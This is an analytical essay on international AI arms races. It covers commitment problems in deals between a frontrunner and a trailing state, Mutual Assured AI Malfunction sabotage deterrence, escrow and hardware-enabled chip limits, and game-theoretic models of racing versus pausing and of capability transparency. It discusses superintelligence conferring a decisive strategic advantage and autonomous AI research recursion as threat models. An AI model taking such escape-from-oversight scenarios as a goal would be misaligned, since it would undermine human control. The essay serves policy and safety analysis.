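How long uncertainty about who will lead lasts depends on how predictable AI progress is. The newsletter essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that it will last. New algorithms keep overturning forecasts based on computing power, and technologies often perform unexpectedly in war. Spies may also have stolen more than their victims realise. Chinese hackers were inside critical American infrastructure for years before they were discovered in 2023. On this view, no government can be justifiably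 confident of winning, and it would be dangerous if one became so. A rival that believed it was losing might take extreme measures, such as a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable data centres. But the essay also raises a concern close to Kreps's, that governments can interpret the same uncertain situation so differently that one side's hedging looks like aggression to the other.

### Agreeing before the facts are in

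The ignorance that makes an early deal possible can also make it a bad one. Forethought compares this with Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people did not understand what the vouchers were worth and sold them almost immediately for very little, while a few insiders became enormously rich. A government that signed away part of the future before it understood what AI could do might similarly regret it, even if it had correctly judged its odds of winning.

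A deal that covers only the next twenty years or so would limit the damage. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and Forethought suggests this may have made the treaty possible. But for AI, an expiry date would bring back much of the risk the deal was meant to remove. If one state had become much stronger by then, it could demand better terms, and as the date approached, both states would have reason to race for the stronger position. A permanent deal would avoid the renegotiation, but it would still depend on the state that pulled ahead keeping its promise.

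## Why promises become hard to believe when power is shifting

A state that promises to share its winnings will have to do so later, when nobody may be able to force it to. Both sides can foresee this, so the one that expects to fall behind may reject terms it would have accepted if it could hold the other side to them. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one party will later want to break it and be able to.

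Fearon used the idea to explain preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. The states in his model know everything about each other, and both would like to avoid the damage of fighting. The declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise never to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia could have pressed harder anyway, and Austria would have had to concede, so the promise was hardly worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this fear produced the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria impose its will on Serbia. He thinks the fear made German leaders more willing to risk war.

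### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a frontrunner and a trailing state divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. In any period the trailing state can use force, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The trailing state's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.1 from the next period onward.

Acting now is worth 3 to the trailing state, or 0.3 of the total. If it waits, the frontrunner can concede the entire first period, worth 1. After that, the frontrunner has no reason to concede more than 0.1 per period, because the trailing state could no longer expect more than that from a fight. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Acting also brings losses, but these reduce the value of both options equally. The trailing state bears them directly if it acts now, and if it waits, they make its later threat to act less valuable, so the frontrunner can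 offer that much less.

Both states would prefer a peaceful split, with 3 for the trailing state and 7 for the frontrunner, because each would get what it expects from the fight without the cost. The frontrunner would have to concede the whole first period, worth 1, and then another 2 over the remaining nine. But once the second period began, it could give the trailing state only 0.9 instead of the promised 2, so it would gain 1.1 by breaking its promise.

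| Trailing state's chance of winning, by period | Value of acting now | Value of waiting, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 throughout | 3 | 3.7 |
| 0.3, then 0.1 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 0.3, 0.2, then 0.1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.3, 0.23, 0.17, then 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |

A large gap doesn't make promises hard to believe if it is stable. A trailing state whose chance is 0.1 throughout will get little from any deal, but it can believe the frontrunner's promise to provide that little. Promises become hard to believe when the trailing state's chance falls too quickly. If the same fall is spread over three steps, the trailing state no longer has a motive to act. The frontrunner then concedes 0.9 of the first period, 0.77 of the second, 0.63 of the third and 0.1 of each one after that. The trailing state ends up just as weak, but each loss is small enough for a concession in the current period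 to make up for it.

These figures assume that the frontrunner keeps everything the two states save by avoiding a later fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, allowed the frontrunner to share those savings and found that bargaining still breaks down whenever power shifts by more in one period than the surplus from a deal, which is the two states' combined cost of fighting. In the example, the frontrunner expects 7 from a fight now and 8.1 from a fight one period later, before costs, so the shift is 1.1. If the combined cost is below 1.1, the trailing state fights now. If fighting would be more destructive, power can shift faster before bargaining breaks down.

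### What an AI lead does to a promise

A country's lead in AI could grow very quickly if AI systems took over improving AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 percent chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, other countries could not then enforce the treaties it had signed earlier. The deal that Forethought compares to insurance has this weakness, because the state that owes the payout may be one that no other state can force to pay.

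Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. Most of the usual methods are weak. A government can stake its reputation, but a dominant state would care less about what others thought of it, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work either. A state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from keeping them calm than a peaceful state would, so it would spend the money too.

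Rivals who trust today's leaders may still worry about their successors, or about how the same leaders would behave once domination became easy. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes. The wording would need care, because a 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might be over sooner.

The problem is less severe if the trailing state doubts that the shift will be so complete. Patell and Guest point out that it may not believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that the United States would use one to destroy other states. In the worked example, the trailing state's later chance of winning is 0.1, but it would be willing to wait if that chance were above about 0.22. Nuclear weapons might keep the chance that high. In his chapter for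 Kreps and colleagues, Fearon notes that even with a perfect missile shield, a country's rival could still smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. A disarming strike would also have to work the first time, without a realistic test. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that governments act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

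The frontrunner can also be the declining state. A long pause like the one Gan models would shrink its lead, so if it doubted that the follower would keep its promises, it would be tempted to end the pause while the lead was still useful.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A trailing state that can't trust a promise may try to stop the shift in power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance through AI. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Sabotage might begin with cyberattacks on data centres and escalate to missile strikes. If the threat of sabotage deters the frontrunner from making the bid, the trailing state's position doesn't collapse, and neither state has to rely on the other's goodwill.

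Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, present this as a route to agreements. They argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, open those projects to verification, and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

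Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence depends on conditions that AI lacks. A missile launch is unmistakable and retaliation is close to certain. AI improves gradually, so a frontrunner could advance without taking any step that clearly justified an attack. It could also hide its data centres or rebuild them after an attack. The frontrunner may also be able to deter sabotage, since American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

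Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would come before any attack by the other side, so it doesn't require certain retaliation. They also argue that vague red lines can deter, citing the same American nuclear threat, since nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on critical infrastructure would trigger it. This answers one objection but strengthens another, because if vague threats deter, a vague American threat should deter China from sabotaging American data centres.

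A different objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND, is that a state gains little by giving in, because halting its programme leaves it about as badly off as having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying the state would give in.

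Sabotage also has to come in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that there must be some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before superintelligence arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days to weeks, in which case the trailing state might discover the shift only after it had happened.

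In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If it did, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent, though these figures are one researcher's guesses. China would have little reason to attack if it expected to follow closely behind. A wide gap gives it a stronger motive, and it doesn't need equally good AI to cut a cable or launch a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. The threat of attack can therefore persist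 when the gap is wide, which is also when it is most dangerous.

### Slowing the shift

Under balanced growth, the two states would raise their AI capabilities slowly and together. The frontrunner might accept this to avoid an attack. Fearon cites a precedent from European balance-of-power politics, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains. Sharing technology could serve the same purpose. A large gap doesn't rule out balanced growth in principle, because the trailing state in the worked example could accept a large gap that didn't grow. The difficulty is that the frontrunner must hold back for years and let others see that it is doing so.

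Renegotiating in stages requires less trust, since each deal reflects the balance of power at the time and lasts only until the next. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which a state gives up land piece by piece, and every piece makes its rival stronger. As long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, the state never fights, even as it grows weaker, because its rival never demands more than it will give up without fighting. It does fight if one of the pieces, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance of power abruptly.

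Fully automated AI research could suddenly shift power toward the state that achieves it. Negotiators would therefore do better to tie the stages of an AI deal to capabilities than to dates, and to require a new agreement before either side crosses such a threshold. Staging can work when the gap is large but changes slowly, although the trailing state would get poor terms that might worsen with each round. It fails if the gap changes suddenly between rounds.

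Both governments could also make a jump less frightening by becoming more resilient, so that being second would be less disastrous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) both favour this. A trailing state could pursue resilience however far behind it was, without believing anyone's promise. But it would probably be expensive, and Powell shows that a state may choose war if it expects deterring a rival permanently to cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

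### Giving others a hold over the frontrunner

In a joint project, the two states would build the most advanced AI together, so neither would have a private lead to exploit. But one of them could seize the project if the data centre were on its territory, and either could keep developing AI in secret at home. Splitting the hardware between the two countries would help if neither half were much use alone. This is most plausible when the two states have similar capabilities. A state far ahead would contribute most of the expertise and could more easily carry on without its partner.

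A dominant state could ignore an outside enforcer, so Patell and Guest propose an *escrow* arrangement, in which the United States would place assets with a third party in advance and lose them if it broke its promise. In the worked example, the deposit would have to be worth more than the 1.1 that the frontrunner gains by cheating. If AI made every period after the first worth 10 instead of 1, acting now would be worth 27.3 to the trailing state and waiting at most 10. The deposit would then have to exceed 17.3, when the entire prize in the first period is worth 1. No government could put up that much beforehand. Patell and Guest therefore look for assets that would keep their value, and even mention historical artefacts.

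Their more practical suggestion is to keep a large share of American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, so there would be no date on which the deposit was returned and the promise lapsed. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a violation. A dominant United States might try to take them by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. Escrow could still restrain a frontrunner with a large lead, provided that it did not have enough chips at home to do without the foreign ones.

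### Limits built into the hardware

Chips that block forbidden uses reduce what a state can gain by cheating, so an agreement that uses them depends less on anyone's power to punish cheating. But both sides would have to trust the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each bloc could supply its own security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

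A state would need to compromise many chips to train a forbidden model in secret, but might need to compromise only one to smuggle out an existing powerful model. Hardware guarantees are therefore likely to be better at preventing new breakthroughs than at containing existing ones. Patell and Guest add that permitted research could still lead to new weapons, and that the hardware technology may take several years to develop.

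A wide power gap doesn't weaken the restrictions on a chip, but they have to be installed before the frontrunner can dominate its rivals, because it might refuse to install them later. Even once they are installed, it could expel the inspectors and start making unrestricted chips. But building up a stock of them would take time, and in the worked example, stretching the shift in power from one period to three was enough to make waiting worthwhile.

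## How the size of the gap affects the incentive to race

The danger of an AI race depends on how much care the competitors take, which may depend on how far apart they are. In most of the examples so far, that danger was treated as fixed.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem that later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the *enmity* between them, which ranges from 0 to 1.

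Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a safe win by its rival half as much as its own. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a 60 percent chance of success. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, for a chance of success of almost 30 percent. It does just as well by letting the leader win, because a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5 is also worth 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Teams that are level therefore take no precautions, and a leader takes every precaution once its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

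Armstrong and colleagues did not model a treaty, but their payoffs show what one would be worth. With enmity at 0.5, a rule that made both teams fully safe would gain the leader almost 1 and the second team almost 0.5 if they were nearly level. With a lead of 0.3, they would gain 0.4 and 0.2, and with a lead of 0.5 they would gain nothing. The second team would also be most tempted to cheat in a close race. If it were only 0.1 behind, it could win with a safety level just under 0.9, and winning that way would be worth far more to it than the 0.5 it would get by complying. In this model, a treaty therefore becomes easier to keep as the gap grows, but also less necessary.

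### Racing or pausing

Roussel and colleagues replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing. A state that wins while racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins while pausing has none. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ))

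where σ is the uncertainty about what superintelligence will take. When σ is small, the race has high *decisiveness*, meaning that even a small lead makes victory very likely. Racing while the other state pauses is worth as much as 0.15 of extra capability.

In a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, a gap of 0.22 gives the frontrunner a 90 percent chance of winning. If it alone raced, its chance would rise to 98 percent, a small gain for accepting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the trailing state alone raced, its chance would more than triple, from 10 to 33 percent.

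Roussel and colleagues derived how costly a catastrophe must be before a state will pause. If *W* is the winner's advantage and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

and will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the two thresholds are about 5.2*q* − 1 and 19.7*q* − 1. Because *q* is the rival's chance, a wider gap lowers both thresholds for the frontrunner and raises both for the trailing state. This gives the following stable outcomes.

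| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Even odds | Frontrunner has a 70% chance | Frontrunner has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Only the trailing state races |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Both race | Only the trailing state races |
| 4 | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

The effect of a wider gap depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be. If they think it is twice as bad as winning is good, a wider gap rules out a joint pause that evenly matched states could have managed. If they think it is four times as bad, a gap of 0.22 makes a joint pause the only stable outcome.

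Roussel and colleagues conclude that the temptation to race is strongest near parity. Their formulas support this in one respect. At even odds, both states could end up racing at any cost below 8.9, compared with about 1 when the frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning. But a moderate lead is worse in another respect. Racing is the *only* stable outcome for costs up to 1.6 at even odds, and this limit rises to about 3.1 when the frontrunner's chance is 79 percent, then falls to zero at about 95 percent. The gap at 79 percent is 0.13, slightly less than the advantage a state gains by racing when the other doesn't. The trailing state could therefore just overtake a frontrunner that paused, which gives the frontrunner a strong reason to keep racing.

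Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, evenly matched states can both pause once the cost exceeds about 0.8, and certainly will above 2.2. The same gap of 0.22 then gives the frontrunner only a 75 percent chance of winning, and both states pause at any cost above 1.6 instead of 3.7. A smaller winner's advantage also makes a pause easier. With *W* at 0.7 and σ back at 0.1, evenly matched states can both pause once the cost exceeds 0.8.

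### When each state waits for the other

When mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, the states would rather pause together, but neither wants to pause alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is this kind of problem, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race whatever the other did. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will.

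In Roussel and colleagues' model, with even odds and σ at 0.1, a state would need to be about 79 percent sure that its rival would also pause when the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2, and 31 percent sure when it is set at 4. A government that was only mildly worried about a catastrophe would therefore need very good verification before it paused.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries. They tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and cooperation is more stable when the risk is greater. In the model, then, a race can start without a power gap.

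A wide gap can solve the problem of trust. If the frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 4, it will pause whatever its rival does. The trailing state knows this, and with a loss that large it prefers to pause too.

### Cheap restraint and a harder agreement

A lead can make it easier for the frontrunner to hold back on its own while making a joint limit harder to agree on. When the frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning, it will pause alone once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1, but the trailing state won't join the pause until the harm reaches 3.7. A frontrunner's caution is therefore not evidence that a treaty is close.

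The frontrunner can still cut the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to 5 percent by not racing, because the trailing state wins only a third of the time when it races alone. If the frontrunner's chance of winning were 99 percent, the risk would be below 1 percent. As the gap grows, a treaty becomes harder to reach, but it would also reduce the risk by less.

Compensation could remove the trailing state's remaining incentive to race. If a catastrophe means a loss of 2, the trailing state gains 0.08 by racing against a paused frontrunner, while the frontrunner would gain 0.33 if its rival paused too. The frontrunner could therefore make up the 0.08 and keep most of its own gain. Here the trailing state would receive the compensation, whereas in the earlier catastrophe example the frontrunner needed extra to accept an equal split.

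The payment goes the other way because, in Roussel and colleagues' model, one state still wins the prize when both pause, and the frontrunner's odds are the same as in a race. The pause makes development safe without stopping it, which suits the state that is ahead. If a moratorium instead left nobody with superintelligence, and each state valued that outcome at 0.5, both would prefer it to a race at even odds. With a 90 percent chance of winning, the frontrunner would prefer the race unless the loss from a catastrophe was more than about 1.8, while the trailing state would prefer the moratorium however large the loss. Which state holds out therefore depends on whether the deal preserves the frontrunner's lead.

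The model also ends when one state builds superintelligence, so the loser's carelessness does no harm in it. Gan's simulations showed that a frontrunner's restraint protects much less if the trailing programme stays dangerous until it is complete.

### Letting the follower catch up

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner that pauses keeps a good chance of winning. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider a harsher case, in which the follower keeps racing until it draws level. They model two companies, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each company chooses its speed of development, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced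 company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, both companies face a continuous risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk, called the *hazard*, can rise with the distance above the threshold.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. They compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, both companies always advance at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races until it draws level. The company ahead may race to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then stops until its rival or the threshold catches up. Once both companies and the threshold are level, both companies advance at speed *g*.

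Which strategy is stable depends on the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | Stable strategies |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The limits are easiest to understand when the hazard is constant. If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and avoiding a hazard smaller than this isn't worth the lost growth. If the rival will race anyway, a company that slows down also loses ground, so it gives up (1 − *g*)α, and slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, meaning that safety advances at half the speed of a race, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

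Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. But racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can race.

Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, between the two limits. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it expects its rival to pace after catching up, it slows down and lets the rival catch up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races, because racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of its current profit and slowing down is worth 0.3396.

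The size of the lead also affects whether the leader slows down. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same other numbers, the leader will slow down for a rival that then paces only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a larger lead, it would spend so long giving up its advantage that it does better to race indefinitely. A leader at the threshold will slow down regardless of the size of its lead only when the hazard is above the upper limit. A leader that slows down here eventually loses its whole lead, so a larger lead can discourage restraint, contrary to the idea that a state that is ahead gives up little by slowing down.

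The companies in this model have the same top speed, so neither can pull away while the other races. The model therefore poorly fits a race in which the frontrunner has many more chips. The companies also care only about their own profits, whereas a government would presumably count the harm to its citizens. Fudenberg and Koh note that counting this harm would make pacing easier to sustain, while hidden capabilities would make it harder.

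### How much a frontrunner can achieve alone

In Gan's scenario, a leader can pause alone for a year before the follower catches up, but the effect of restraint also depends on its form. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader itself less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world as a whole if the follower is racing. Such a ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end of development, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. Requiring a minimum amount of computing power for safety research spreads the delay more evenly.

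*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also models three equal AI labs. In the main scenario, the labs race and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule on how much computing power they put into research, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 percent. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. Most of the pressure to race in this scenario comes from competition for the prize. A frontrunner with a long lead would face less of that pressure than these labs, but it still couldn't set its rivals' pace.

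A frontrunner also may not spend its advantage on safety, though Anthropic's case for a comfortable lead depends on it doing so. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market.

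### When a trailing state gambles

A trailing state may also deploy a technology before understanding it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how a technology works. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more capable version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and defeat lowers the loser's utility by the level of enmity between the two states, which is always less than 1.

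In a simplified version, the trailing state is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has, it has a 39 percent chance of victory, an 11 percent chance of disaster, and a 50 percent chance that the deployment fails and it loses anyway. Deploying therefore halves its chance of losing to its rival, so the gamble is worth taking if half the enmity is greater than the 0.11 risk of disaster, which means enmity must be above 0.22. If its technology were worse and the chance of victory were only 9 percent, with the same risk of disaster, enmity would have to be above 0.55.

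Stafford and colleagues found that when enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, the race is most dangerous while that state is behind. If it catches up, the danger falls because it can deploy an equally effective system that it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the trailing state is too weak, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. They compare this to a running race, where runners far behind give up, but those slightly closer know they can win only by cutting corners. The leader may also take more risks, to finish before its rival's risk-taking goes wrong.

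This broadly agrees with the 79 percent peak in Roussel and colleagues' thresholds. Both models suggest that a gap can be most dangerous when the trailing state is too far behind to win safely but close enough to win by being reckless. As a gap grows from zero, the incentive to race may therefore strengthen at first and then weaken.

However, Stafford and colleagues assume that a deployment's chance of success doesn't depend on how far ahead the rival is. A trailing state in their model therefore always has some hope, whereas a real one might give up. They expect that if the model allowed for this, corner-cutting would be greatest around the point where the trailing state was about to give up.

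They also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, the states can avoid deploying their riskiest versions at every stage only if the chance of disaster is above about 17 percent. If safety research lowered the chance to just below that level, both states would deploy, and the overall risk would rise. A frontrunner that shared safety methods to win its rival's consent would have to be confident that the methods were good enough to avoid this.

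### An experiment on falling behind

There is very little evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people to play a simple race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

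Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, which weakly supports the idea that a trailing state will be reckless. When both players had just played safe, being further ahead reduced unsafe choices, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The effect of position also depended on what the player had done in the previous round.

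The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so than after the opponent had played safe. If governments behaved similarly, a frontrunner's visible restraint might reduce its rival's risk-taking more than the models predict. But the players risked only their own winnings, which is far less than a government could lose.

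## Whether openness about relative capabilities helps

The players in that experiment could see what their opponents had just done. Governments see much less of each other's AI programmes. They might want to know how capable a rival's AI is, which shows who is ahead, or whether the rival is keeping to an agreement. These are separate questions. An inspector who finds a data centre switched off can confirm that its owner is observing a pause without learning how good the owner's models are.

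### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, where teams trade safety for speed, more information can make a disaster more likely. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. If there are two teams and the enmity between them is *e*, they choose these safety levels, up to a maximum of 1:

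- µ/(2*e*) for both teams, if neither knows any capability
- *x*/(1 + *e*) for a team that knows only its own capability, *x*
- Δ/*e* for the leading team, if both know that it is ahead by Δ

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity | Highest possible capability (µ) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
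|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because no team learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was near this state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Governments today know at least roughly what their own country's AI can do, so they can choose only between the last two columns.

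Openness is safer in some cases and more dangerous in others. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks only if they are weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. Such pairings quickly become rare as the range of possible capabilities widens. Teams that know both capabilities take risks whenever the two are close, even if both teams are strong. Close capabilities also become rarer as the range widens, but more slowly.

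### Races decided partly by luck

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the same payoffs (1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity for a rival's safe win) but made the result partly a matter of luck. State *i*'s performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of beating state *j* is

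e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

This is a *logistic contest function*, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 2, 73 percent when it is 10 and 99 percent when it is 50. (Roussel and colleagues' formula has the same shape, with their σ in place of 1/*m*.)

If both states know both capabilities and enmity is 0.9, the model gives these chances of disaster.

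| Decisiveness (*m*) | States are level | Capability gap of 0.5 | Capability gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 54% | 4% |

Revealing capabilities calms rivals who turn out to be far apart and alarms those who turn out to be close, except when luck matters most. Whether openness is safer on average depends on decisiveness (*m*), which is how strongly a performance lead affects who wins. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above about 6. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent. In less decisive races, states that know they are level mostly don't cut corners on safety, because they would gain little by it.

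Two Cold War episodes illustrate how information about a rival's capabilities can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. But when the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed the relative positions of two close rivals, President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, began to hurry it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not much of a test of it.

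Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb required, and the United States spent heavily to get one first. If AI follows a similar course, openness about who is ahead will be safest early in the race and more dangerous near the end. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

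### What follows for an agreement

Both models measure the risk of disaster when there is no agreement. But states race if they fail to agree, so information that makes the race more dangerous also makes an agreement more valuable.

In the example with *m* at 5 and enmity at 0.9, if the two states know they are level, a rule that made both take every precaution would raise each one's payoff from 0.244 to 0.550. If they know that one is ahead by 1, the same rule raises the frontrunner's payoff from 0.849 to 0.994 but lowers the trailing state's from 0.137 to 0.106, because the trailing state can no longer hope to win by being reckless. The frontrunner gains enough to compensate the trailing state, but the total gain from the rule is only 0.114, compared with 0.611 for level rivals.

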